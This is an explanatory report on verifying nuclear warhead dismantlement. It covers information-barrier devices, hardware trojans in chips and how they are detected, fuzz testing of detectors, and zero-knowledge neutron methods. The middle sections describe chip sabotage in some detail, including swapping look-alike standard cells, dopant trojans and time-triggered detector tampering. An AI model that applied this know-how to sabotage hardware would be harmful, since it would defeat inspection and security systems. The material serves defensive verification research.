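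American laboratories built two prototypes. They demonstrated the first to Russian and IAEA experts at Los Alamos in June 1999, using small plutonium sources. The second, the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier (AMS/IB), followed in August 2000, outside the Initiative but with many of the same experts. Four of its computers collected data and a fifth combined the results. The system checked six attributes: the original three, the plutonium's age, the absence of plutonium oxide, and the item's symmetry.

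In the AMS/IB demonstration, the Americans measured a real component of an American weapon in front of Russian visitors. About a decade later, Nicholas and colleagues called this the only measurement of its kind. The visitors also chose one plutonium oxide sample for the Americans to measure again, and watched the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, they could approach the equipment and question its designers only after the Americans had shut it down. This helped them understand how it worked, but a supervised look at a machine the host has built and kept is well short of authentication.

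### Why the Initiative ended

The American and Russian governments closed the Initiative in September 2002, after nearly 200 meetings. Cliff and colleagues give several reasons. The United States wanted both countries to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms, but the Americans planned to submit whole pits, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get permission from Moscow to negotiate an agreement. Both countries also had new presidents with other priorities, and a separate deal on surplus plutonium, signed in 2000, had reduced some of the political interest in the Initiative.

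The experts had also not settled how to authenticate the equipment. If the IAEA supplied it, each state would want to examine it first, which could take up to 18 months. Mayhew adds in *Verification Is Possible* (2021) that a state might reject the equipment without giving a reason, or never return it. If the state supplied the equipment, the IAEA could take away one of several copies for study and seal the rest. The experts thought this more workable. They had also not agreed on what should happen if an item failed.

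Their final summary nevertheless stated that they had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out such a mission. This was optimistic, since the IAEA had no tested way to show that the lights showed the true result. Mayhew considers the loss of political will the bigger problem, and the political reasons that Cliff and colleagues list support him. He also thinks the three parties could probably have resolved authentication with more time. That is harder to judge, because American and Russian scientists had seven more years to work on the AVNG and still did not resolve authentication.

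### Three days in Sarov

The scientists continued under a separate agreement between the two countries. The United States paid for the AVNG, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it. The device relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American systems had, and the Russians shielded a whole room instead of separate cabinets (Smith and MacArthur, 2019, *AVNG*).

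VNIIEF demonstrated the machine to American observers over three days in June 2009. The observers sat in a conference room in an unrestricted part of the site, linked by telephone to the secure area where the machine was. The Russians filmed the measurements in the morning, and the Americans watched the film in the afternoon with Russian experts beside them.

*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Americans tried to make sure the film was genuine. Each morning they handed over an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's film. They telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera. At one point they also chose which plutonium source the machine would measure next.

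The Russians had made four plutonium sources for the project. The thresholds were 2 kilograms for mass and 0.1 for the isotope ratio. A 3.5-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.07 produced three green lights. The machine also gave correct results for a 1-kilogram source with the same ratio, a source with a ratio of 0.25, and an imitation that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The account of the three days of measurements does not include the fourth source, which was at both thresholds, with a mass of 2 kilograms and a ratio of 0.10.

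The machine recognised unclassified containers by grooves in their sides. To imitate a secret item, the operators filled in the groove on one container, removed the external monitor, set the alarms and measured it again. The demonstration therefore included a measurement in secure mode, although everyone knew what the source contained. They then opened a door, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the machine shut down as designed each time.

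The baggage tags and the waving gave the Americans good reason to believe the film was not an old recording, but could not show that the machine was free of hidden switches. Thron and colleagues list other grounds for confidence: the two sides had designed the system together, the Americans had studied its plans for years, and the Russians had built it from simple modules. The Americans had also checked the analysis of test data on the plutonium sources. But neither Thron and colleagues nor Kondratov and colleagues mention any American examining the machine itself afterwards.

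Luke (2010), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, acknowledges in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that joint measurements on known plutonium were "not the ideal solution" for authentication. Luke also thought the project had taken much too long, with delays from staff turnover. The IAEA, for which the three parties had first designed the AVNG, would still have needed to authenticate it separately.

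### Neither side's conditions met together

Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that thirty years of research had produced no information barrier that met both sides' conditions. The host must let the device measure secret items, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result, which might require direct access to the equipment afterwards. Neither of the two big demonstrations met both conditions. The AMS/IB measured a real weapon component, but the Russian visitors could not authenticate it. The AVNG's designers paid much more attention to authentication, but in Sarov the machine measured nothing secret, and the Americans saw it only on film.

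Researchers have since tried simpler processors, a joint British–Norwegian device and methods that avoid electronics. In April 2026 Mayhew and colleagues described the existing systems as "somewhat mature" but wrote that no treaty had used one. Their survey identifies no device that has satisfied both the host and the inspector when used on a real warhead. A United Nations group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament is due to begin work in 2027.

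## Can anyone prove that a chip hides no sabotage?

An inspector who has studied every drawing of an information barrier still has to trust that its chips contain no hardware trojans, which are hidden malicious changes to a chip or circuit. A trojan might inflate a detector's count, leak a secret or shut the device down on command.

### Where a change can enter

Many people work on a chip before it reaches a detector. Its designers rely on specialised software and on ready-made circuit blocks from other companies, and either could introduce a hidden change. The design firm then sends a file describing the finished layout to a foundry, a chip factory that usually belongs to another company. The foundry uses the file to make masks, the stencils for printing the circuit onto silicon.

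An attacker could alter the file on its way to the foundry, tamper with the masks or the manufacturing process, or swap finished chips during shipping. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a single person with access to the files could make a change that the normal production steps would then carry through to the chip.

The host also has a chance to sabotage treaty equipment when it examines the equipment or stores it between inspections. The host could hardly rewire a finished chip, but it could swap in one it had prepared in advance.

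Functional tests, which feed a chip various inputs and check the outputs, may miss a trojan that activates only on a particular input. If that input is a single 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

Dorschel and colleagues and *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describe several other ways to look for a trojan:

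| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring power use or electromagnetic emissions | A known-good chip for comparison | Trojans smaller than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design |
| Detection circuits built into the chip | An honest manufacturer | Trojans whose maker also disabled the detection circuits |
| X-ray or infrared images of the intact chip | A particle accelerator, for the sharpest X-ray images | Fine details, if the examiner has weaker equipment |
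| Electron microscope images | A trusted design file or known-good chip, and a sample to destroy | Changes that look the same as the original |
| Electron microscope images that show dopants | A sample to destroy, and much more time and money | Changes outside the area the examiner can afford to image |

A known-good chip is hard to obtain when a rival may have tampered with the whole supply, because proving that even one chip is clean is the problem to be solved. Design files are easier to share, and much recent research therefore compares chips with their design files.

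### Forty changes in 3.4 million cells

Chips consist largely of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a small logical operation. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an electron microscope could reveal altered cells in chips from four manufacturing generations, named after feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm).

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that one team could not put trojans into finished chips, so it altered the design files. It made ten changes per chip, adding four cells and replacing six. The other team had to find the mismatches between chip and file without knowing what they were or where to look. It removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and lined up thousands of images with the design file. Software then compared each cell with another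 of the same type.

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. They also had 517 false alarms, which somebody would have to check by eye. Dust or debris had affected 161 cells.

Puschner and colleagues suggested that better microscopes and software would improve the results. Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the same images to find out whether the problem came from the images or from the cells themselves. They looked at vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, they combined 50 images to remove most of the noise, then compared the dot patterns of cells with different functions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 for the 28 nm chip.

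| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Hours of microscope time | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Replaced cells found in 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms about replaced cells in 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found in 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms about replaced cells in 2026 | 30 | More than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
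| Pairs of different cells with identical dot patterns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The new method found every replaced cell, though bright flaws in the 65 nm images produced thousands of false alarms. The team in 2023 had chosen its replacements at random, whereas a skilled attacker would choose from the pairs in the last row. The cells in most of these pairs are opposites, such as one that passes a signal on unchanged and a twin that reverses it. No amount of sharpening would separate their dot patterns in this kind of image. Dorschel and colleagues showed in simulation that swapping just two cells for their twins in a 28 nm processor gave every program full privileges. They did not manufacture the altered design.

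They also found that a designer can make any swap visible by avoiding the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. In their 28 nm design, this increased the chip's area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by only 0.022 percent. However, the designer has to do this before manufacture, so it doesn't help an inspector who receives an existing commercial chip.

It is less clear how far these results apply to newer chips. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink, but they had only one set of cells from each generation. Imaging was also slow, taking 36 hours for just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would need more than three years to image 800 square millimetres, roughly the area of a large AI processor, whose features are also much finer.

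Chip designers have also tried to prevent sabotage. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams arranged 7 nm chip layouts to stop anyone from inserting a trojan, while three experts attacked their work. Even the best-optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

### Changes with no visible shape

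A trojan can be built into a chip without adding components or rearranging the wiring. In 2013 Becker and colleagues demonstrated this by altering the dopants, the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon to control how transistors conduct. Dorschel and colleagues cite this work as an example of a change that can escape both optical inspection and electrical testing.

In 2014 Sugawara and colleagues showed that some microscope techniques can reveal differences in dopants. Writers on AI verification therefore overstate the difficulty when they describe dopant trojans, as they sometimes do, as nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues accept that these differences can be seen, but expect good images of a whole chip to be costly and difficult to get. Dopant trojans therefore make a thorough examination much more expensive, which may be enough for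 an attacker if the inspector can afford to examine only a few chips.

A more basic limit of all the comparisons with design files is that they can't detect a trojan in the original file. If a designer working for one of the rivals hid one there, the chip would match the file perfectly. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original file is clean, and so do Dorschel and colleagues.

### Which unit to destroy

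Joint design, as in the AVNG project, can make the file more trustworthy, but the two sides still have to find out whether the finished equipment matches it.

Buying parts from several suppliers makes sabotage harder, because a change at one factory will not affect a device built from another factory's chips. If two devices built from different suppliers' chips give different results for the same measurement, something is wrong with at least one of them. American engineers took a related precaution between 2005 and 2008 with a system that measured plutonium attributes. According to Yan and Glaser, they built it from ordinary commercial parts using "blind-buying and random selection". A supplier that does not know which of its chips will go into a treaty device has to alter many of them to be sure of affecting the right one.

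Random selection also solves the problem that the microscope destroys the chip it examines, because inspectors can examine some units from a batch and use others. Suppose someone has altered a share f of a large batch, and examination always exposes a change. If inspectors examine k randomly chosen units, the chance that they find at least one altered unit is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If a tenth of the units are altered, inspectors who destroy 10 have a 65 percent chance of finding an altered one, and destroying 30 raises the chance to 96 percent. If only one unit in a hundred is altered, destroying 30 gives a 26 percent chance, and the inspectors would have to destroy about 300 to reach 95 percent.

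The formula overstates the chance of detection if the examination can miss alterations. If it exposes an altered unit only half the time, destroying 30 units from a batch with a tenth altered gives a 79 percent chance of finding at least one, instead of 96 percent. Even the lower figure assumes that misses are independent. If every altered chip has the same pair of look-alike cells swapped, a microscope that misses the change once will miss it every time. Comparing the chips with one another won't help either if the foundry changed the mask, because they will all contain the same trojan.

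*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that protects the host. The inspector supplies n copies of the equipment, the host destroys all but two, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. The paper puts the chance of an undetected substitution at 2 ÷ (n(n − 1)), or about 2 percent with ten copies, which is the chance that two altered copies both survive. The host should be more cautious if one altered copy can do harm, because a single altered copy out of ten has a 20 percent chance of being among the last two.

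Kowitt and colleagues credit the scheme to Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), which also calls for the two sides to negotiate how to check the equipment before and after the measurements. The second check matters because random selection can't detect later tampering. Suppose all ten copies are clean, and the inspectors choose one for use, examine the other nine destructively and find nothing wrong. If the host then gets into the storeroom and alters the chosen copy, the nine examinations would not reveal the change.

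The two sides can reduce this risk by choosing which equipment to use as late as possible. Reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories (2015) thought that last-minute selection could be a valuable part of a verification system, despite some technical difficulties. The equipment still needs a joint guard or sealed storage between selection and use, as New START detectors did.

### Replaying secret inputs

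Vavrek and colleagues looked for a way to test the very detector that the host had held, without taking it apart. They adapted fuzz testing, a technique from the late 1980s in which programmers feed random inputs to software to see whether it crashes. In differential fuzz testing, they give the same random inputs to two versions of a program and compare the outputs. Vavrek and colleagues compared one detector with itself at two different times:

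1. The inspector runs the detector through a random sequence of settings and records the results.
2. The host takes the detector away for certification, and may tamper with it.
3. Both sides make the treaty measurement.
4. The host returns the detector, and the inspector replays the same sequence.

The sequence stays secret, so the host cannot prepare the right answers in advance. The test also covers the whole instrument, including its electronics and the software libraries its main program uses. A hash of the main program would not reveal a change to either.

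For the demonstration, the researchers connected a sodium iodide gamma-ray detector, similar to the one in TRIS, to a small commercial computer and placed a weak caesium-137 source beside it. Each sequence had 100 measurements of 30 seconds each. They varied the amplification and the width of the electronic pulses, and in one test they also changed the computer's clock.

Radioactive decay is random, so the researchers needed a way to tell tampering from chance. They used a form of reduced chi-squared, the measure TRIS uses to compare an item with its template. For each of the detector's 1,024 energy channels, they took the count before (p) and after (p′), calculated (p − p′)² ÷ (p + p′), and then averaged the results. Counts of 100 and 110 in one channel give about 0.5, which is well within chance, while 100 and 130 give 3.9. An average close to 1 means the two spectra differ about as much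 as expected by chance.

The first tampering was the time switch described earlier, which worked only during the hour of the inspection. The secret sequence set the clock to random times across three hours, so about a third of the measurements fell within the switch's active hour. With the alarm threshold at 2, the tampered detector set off 38 alarms in 100 comparisons, while the untouched detector set off none.

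The second kind of tampering did not use a clock. Instead, the malicious code added or removed events to bring the total count closer to the figure for a genuine weapon. The inspector's unusual settings also shifted the total, so the code altered the test measurements too, which set off 70 alarms in 100 comparisons. The untouched detector set off one false alarm, on the first measurement, possibly because it had only just started up.

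The results are clear, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers ran both sequences in the same place within a few hours, whereas a real detector might spend weeks in another country. Sodium iodide detectors' readings change with temperature, and for the second test the researchers had to raise the alarm threshold from 2 to 4, probably because the amplification had drifted. They describe such adjustments as "somewhat ad-hoc". A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms after a long journey might also let a small amount of tampering go undetected.

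A more careful host could also write code that stays idle until it detects plutonium or weapon-grade uranium. Tests with caesium would never trigger it, so the inspector would need calibration sources made of nuclear material, which are much harder to transport and handle. Both kinds of tampering in the demonstration were software changes, so the method remains untested against a trojan in a chip.

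Fuzz testing is weakest for information barriers, where inspectors need it most. An information barrier typically shows one to six bits of output, which leaves little to compare. Devices such as TRIS also have few adjustable settings, because every extra control gives an attacker another way to tamper with the device. Vavrek and colleagues present fuzz testing as one of many tools for making cheating too difficult or expensive, and do not expect it to make cheating impossible.

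### Proof or deterrence

At least one recent proposal for monitoring AI quotes an unnamed review as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The quotation's exact source is uncertain. It does not appear in the conference version of Yan and Glaser's survey of warhead verification, although that version similarly calls hidden trapdoors and unknown leaks "serious obstacles" to using information barriers. Kowitt and colleagues cite the journal version, *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015), when they write that current techniques cannot rule out undeclared circuits among millions of transistors.

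Whatever its source, the sentence fits the later evidence. Dorschel and colleagues go further and say that no defence is practical against an attacker with unrestricted control of manufacturing. They could make progress only by assuming that the attacker could only swap standard cells.

But a treaty may not need proof. A host that wants to cheat in secret has a reason not to if its chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. If that loss would be ten times the gain, a detection chance of just over 10 percent is enough. Destroying 30 units from the batch with one altered unit in a hundred would give a higher chance of detection than that.

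Deterrence is a good answer to the demand for certainty, but it works only if the chance of detection is real. A host can buy the same model of detector and secretly test changes to it until it finds one that the inspector's tests miss. An alarm also doesn't prove intent. The host can blame a speck of dust, a drifting amplifier or a software fault, sometimes correctly, so the two sides need to agree in advance on how to investigate. Deterrence reassures the host less than the inspector, because punishing the inspector would not undo a leak.

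Keeping the evidence can improve the chance of finding sabotage later. Puschner and colleagues missed three changes in the chip images they published in 2023. Dorschel and colleagues found them in the same images three years later, using better software on a laptop. If the inspector keeps the images or a few spare chips, a host that alters a chip today therefore has to fool future examiners too.

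## Can the electronics be made simple enough for both sides to check?

In the early 2000s, a Russian nuclear weapons expert watched an information barrier at work in an American laboratory and remarked, "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it" (quoted in Kütt and Glaser, *Vintage Verification*, 2017). The complaint was reasonable because, as Glaser explained in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the light turn green whenever it likes.

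One answer is to build the machine with so little hardware and software that the other side can check all of it. A general-purpose operating system such as Windows adds millions of lines of code that the measurement never uses but inspectors would still have to examine. Published schematics let outsiders look for mistakes in the design, but they don't show whether a particular unit matches it. Parts made long before a treaty are unlikely to contain sabotage aimed at it, because nobody at the factory could have known what the parts would be used for.

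Most designers of information barriers agreed that simplicity mattered, but Kütt and Glaser found that few had achieved it. Their survey compared the processors:

| System | Processor | Bits handled at once | Clock speed (MHz) | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186, plus a configurable chip | 16 | 6–25 | Custom software |
| AMS/IB | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 32 | 25 and 66 | ROM-DOS, Windows |
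| Next Generation Attribute Measurement System | Intel-type processor for the data | 32 | Not given | Windows XP |
| The same system's barrier | 8051 | 8 | 12 | Custom software |
| TRIS | 586 | 32 | Not given | ROM-DOS |
| Next Generation TRIS | AMD 586, plus a configurable chip | 32 | 133 | ROM-DOS |
| UK–Norway device | ATmega 2560 | 8 | 16 | Custom software |
| IBX | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 32 | 866 | Linux |
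| IBX II | MOS 6502 | 8 | 1 | Apple IIe's built-in software |

Kütt and Glaser's own first attempt, the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX) of 2015, has the fastest processor in the table. It had few components and open-source software, but its processor and circuit board were proprietary. Glaser blames the general trend towards complexity on designers who add "a bell and a whistle here or there" until nobody fully understands the device.

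### A device designed by two countries

In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway started the UK–Norway Initiative, the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and one without to work together on verifying the dismantlement of warheads. They jointly designed an information barrier and built one copy in each country.

Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described the device to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had a germanium detector and a battery-powered box of ordinary commercial electronics. A green light meant the declared material was present, a red light meant there was too little or none, and the box erased its data as soon as the light came on. The electronics were modular, and before a measurement inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then take the removed one apart. After a measurement they might still examine every module except the one that processed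 the data. This exception is awkward because that module decides which light comes on.

The two countries tested both copies in a June 2009 exercise in Norway. They swapped roles to avoid leaking British weapons knowledge. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed "Torland", and the British played inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania" who came to watch the dismantling of an "Odin" bomb, which contained cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. Both devices worked, but the host had supplied them, and the players only pretended that the inspectors had authenticated them beforehand.

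By 2015 the two countries had a version that could test whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the team measured plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and then improved the analysis. The team wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions, to learn which was easier to authenticate.

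Kütt and Glaser praised the open documentation but disliked some of the hardware. The device used two modern microcontrollers whose internal designs were closed, and their built-in flash memory might retain secrets after the power went off. The germanium detector needed cryogenic cooling and unavoidably collected a detailed spectrum. The analysis was also complicated enough to have its own weaknesses. In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (2021), Syed, Hustveit and colleagues ran it on data from used reactor fuel. The results mostly agreed with those of an established program, but other radioactive substances in the fuel caused some discrepancies, and a host might add such substances on purpose.

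Norway and the United Kingdom called the information barrier they had built a research tool and warned that using it in real inspections would be challenging. Høibråten, a scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, said more bluntly in a 2011 presentation, *NWS and NNWS*, that an information barrier is only as good as the trust the parties place in it.

Norway and the United Kingdom also worked with King's College London to run exercises with students, which examined how inspectors come to believe what a host tells them. The researchers distinguished confidence, a judgement based on evidence, from trust, a belief about the other side's intentions. A state that distrusts its partner can still be confident of catching it cheating, and a state that trusts its partner may have little ability to detect cheating. The two countries concluded that verification has to produce high confidence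 whatever the level of trust. They also warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust for confidence.

In another exercise, held at a British weapons site in 2010, the inspectors could not judge how easily the host might fool the detector from outside, because the host refused to explain how its containers were made and gave them little information about the building. Knowing the detector's circuitry could not solve this problem, and the inspectors never worked out a suitable way to use the detector. The two governments came to see verification as a system of parts, each of which might be weak alone.

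### An Apple IIe with a radiation detector

Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a computer from the early 1980s, for their second device, IBX II. Its processor, the MOS 6502, was also used in game consoles and arcade machines. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, compared with millions in a processor from the early 1990s and billions in one today. The 2026 search for altered cells on a single 65 nm chip produced more false alarms than the 6502 has transistors.

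The 6502 is also unusually well understood. Its original design files are not available, but enthusiasts photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and published it. Another project used that circuit to build a large working replica out of individual transistors. An inspector could therefore compare a chip with a public design that neither government had drawn up for a treaty.

The Apple IIe has eight slots for extra circuit boards, and IBX II uses two of them. One board supplies high voltage to a sodium iodide detector like the one in TRIS. When a gamma ray hits the detector's crystal, it causes a flash of light, which a photomultiplier turns into an electrical pulse. The higher the pulse, the more energy the gamma ray left in the crystal. The second board amplifies the pulse, holds its peak steady and converts its height into a number. The computer reads eight bits of this number,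 so it can sort the pulses into 256 channels.

The device takes about 50 microseconds to process each pulse and can't detect another during that time. Kütt and Glaser expect about 2,000 counts a second at a distance of one metre from a typical treaty item. At that rate, the chance that a second pulse arrives within the 50 microseconds is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent. The measurement stops at 262,144 (2¹⁸) counts, which would take 131 seconds, or about 145 seconds if the overlapping pulses are lost.

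Detectors drift, as Vavrek and colleagues found in their fuzz tests, so IBX II recalibrates itself during each measurement. Pieces of welding rod containing thorium surround the crystal and produce a peak in the spectrum at a known energy. The program finds this peak and rescales the spectrum until the peak falls in channel 226. It then merges the channels into twelve broad energy bins. The whole program takes about 4,000 bytes, short enough for a patient inspector to read line by line.

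### Comparing twelve numbers

IBX II is a template system. It compares the count in each bin, Mᵢ, with the count in the same bin of the template, Tᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ

Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out. Dividing by Tᵢ allows for chance, because a bin with a large count will vary by more than a bin with a small one. Here is an invented example with three bins and 15,000 counts in each spectrum:

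| Bin | Template | Genuine item | Contribution to χ² | Fake | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low energy | 10,000 | 9,900 | 1.0 | 9,500 | 25 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 4,050 | 0.6 | 4,000 | 0 |
| High energy | 1,000 | 1,050 | 2.5 | 1,500 | 250 |
| Total | 15,000 | 15,000 | 4.1 | 15,000 | 275 |

The fake has 500 counts too few in one bin and 500 too many in another, but the second difference contributes ten times as much because the expected count in that bin is much smaller.

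Kütt and Glaser reported 450 measurements on laboratory sources. In one set of 150, the old computer produced a spectrum essentially identical to that of a modern instrument. For the inspection test, they made a template from a cobalt-60 source and used the same source as the genuine item. The fake was the cobalt-60 with a weak caesium-137 source placed further from the detector. They compared 150 measurements of each item with the template. The χ² values for the two items did not overlap, and an arbitrary pass mark of 100 separated them.

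This shows that a 1 MHz processor can do the job, but cobalt is an easier test than a real warhead. A genuine warhead may differ slightly from the reference because of its age or manufacture, so the two sides would have to let small differences pass, which would make a careful fake more likely to pass too.

Plutonium measurements provide some evidence as well. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, used spectra of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball from a similar sodium iodide system. With twelve bins and a pass mark of 30, chance alone should fail a genuine item about once in 1,000 measurements. All 100 repeat measurements of the ball passed comfortably. The paper reports no test with a fake ball.

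### Is the old chip really old?

An attacker could swap cells even in a small processor, as Dorschel and colleagues did in simulation, so Glaser goes too far when he says in the Princeton article that it would be basically impossible to build a backdoor into the 6502. The better argument for the 6502 is that an examiner could find the change.

A host could also put a modern chip inside an old package. The counterfeit could behave exactly like a 6502 in tests and still have room for a hidden switch. A real 6502 isn't necessarily old either, since a manufacturer still makes them. Kütt and Glaser suggest several ways to show that a chip is genuine: imaging it with high-resolution X-rays without destroying it, dating the chip or its package by forensic methods, tracing its history, or testing its logic against the known circuit. They argue that only one of these needs to work. X-ray imaging looks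 the most promising, because the 6502's features are about 600 times larger than those of a 14 nm chip. But these methods were plans in 2017 and remained so in 2019. Logic testing alone would be weak evidence, because functional tests miss trojans in any chip.

The parts around the processor vary in how easy they are to check. The logic chips on the detector board are about as simple as chips get. The high-voltage supply is a sealed commercial module, which Kütt and Glaser chose mainly for safety and say they could replace with individual parts. They also suggest building a single-purpose computer with just the 6502 and a little memory, so that nobody would need to check the rest of the Apple. The converter that turns pulses into numbers would still need a thorough check, because a doctored one could feed false data to the processor even if nobody had tampered with the processor itself.

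Kütt and Glaser hope the inspector could supply such a limited device, which would reverse the arrangement in TRIS. The host would then worry about a hidden transmitter, so Kütt and Glaser were considering an enclosure to block radio signals. The designs are public and the parts cost about $250, according to Princeton Engineering, so either side could afford to buy many copies and take some apart. Glaser has invited others to build something simpler or to defeat the device.

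### The secret on a punched card

A system with simple electronics still needs to store the secret template. Glaser, Barak and colleagues propose keeping it on a punched card, which has no hidden electronics and can be read by a simple electromechanical reader. Of the card's 512 bits, 288 store the twelve bins, 16 help detect reading errors, and the host fills the remaining 208 with arbitrary padding. Without padding, an inspector could guess likely templates and check each guess against the card's hash.

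The device displays the hash when the two sides first test the card on a trusted reference warhead. The hash must be the same at later inspections, so the host cannot secretly switch to a card that matches a fake warhead. This is a cryptographic commitment, in which the host fixes the data without revealing them. The remaining weakness is that the device itself calculates the hash, so a doctored device could display the right value for the wrong card. The inspector cannot check the hash independently without reading the secret data.

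The two sides can also choose to reveal only agreed bits of the card by laying a mask with holes over it. One mask in the proposal shows that the plutonium ball produced fewer than 8,192 counts in each of the middle bins and fewer than 4,096 in each of the highest ones. Another uncovers the bin that contains the thorium peak, so that the inspector can check whether the calibration is plausible. If a government later decides that more of the spectrum is harmless, it only has to cut another mask to reveal it.

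### The price of simplicity

The old hardware limits what the device can measure, as Kütt and Glaser acknowledged in a 2018 abstract, also titled *Vintage Verification*. Broad bins and a sodium iodide detector can show that two objects look alike, but not how much plutonium-240 an object contains. IBX II also ignores gamma rays below 150 keV, because containers or deliberate shielding can easily block them. If a treaty required inspectors to measure isotope ratios, they would need a more complicated device, closer to the UK–Norway one.

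A host might also build a fake that gives off the right gamma rays. Glaser, Barak and colleagues say this is harder than it seems, but they still see passive measurements as a first layer. Inspectors could follow up with more demanding tests on a few randomly chosen items.

### Detectors that start partly full

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by never recording the secret. In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving a claim to someone without revealing anything else.

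Their proposal works somewhat like an X-ray but uses neutrons. A beam passes through the warhead, and detectors behind it record how many neutrons get through at each point. That image would reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with the number of counts that the warhead will block. Suppose a detector would record 1,200 counts with nothing in the way, and the host knows that a genuine warhead lets through 500 at that point. The host preloads 700. After the measurement, the total is 1,200, as it is in every other detector, so the inspector sees a flat image with random noise, a result they could have predicted without measuring anything.

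Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version. Their detectors are glass tubes of gel filled with tiny droplets of overheated liquid. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a lasting, visible bubble, so the tube adds up its exposures without electronics. The researchers photographed the tubes, counted the bubbles with software, and checked the counts by eye on large prints.

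The host could instead preload the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector has the host prepare one set of detectors for each item, including the trusted reference warhead, and then randomly decides which set goes with which item. Suppose there are ten items and all but the reference are fakes. The host prepares nine sets to match the fakes and one to match the reference. It escapes detection if the inspector puts the matching set behind the reference, which has a one-in-ten chance of happening. Otherwise at least one item gets the wrong set. If the test misses such a mismatch 10 percent of the time, the host's total chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. Repeating the test with fresh detectors lowers this chance further.

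The "warhead" in the experiment was a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes under a black cover, with seven detectors behind it. Philippe and colleagues tested one matching pattern and four fakes, ten times each, and added up the counts. The matching pattern gave a flat result within the expected noise. Three of the fakes were unmistakable. One had the pattern reversed, one had an extra steel cube and one was missing a steel cube. The fourth had one steel cube replaced with aluminium and gave a smaller mismatch, which a genuine item would produce by chance about once in 77 tests. They suggested repeating the test or using a stricter criterion for such a small change. They used one beam energy and one viewing angle, and left tests with nuclear material for later.

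Both sides still have to trust something. The inspector needs a genuine reference warhead and has to watch the items and detectors until the test is over. Each side checks the strength of the neutron beam with its own instrument, but those instruments measure nothing secret. The host has to follow the protocol exactly, because if it preloads the wrong number, through cheating or carelessness, the inspector sees part of the warhead's image. Philippe and colleagues count this as a deterrent to cheating, but it could also make an honest host nervous. Even the random error in the host's reference image could leak information over many inspections if the host did not measure it precisely enough.

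### A foil as the key

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) chose to scramble the measurement before it reaches the detector. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which an atomic nucleus absorbs a photon of a particular energy and then emits light. Each isotope has its own set of energies. A beam of high-energy X-rays passes through the warhead, whose isotopes absorb some of the photons at those energies. The remaining photons hit a foil containing the same isotopes, in amounts known only to the host, and detectors record the light the foil emits.

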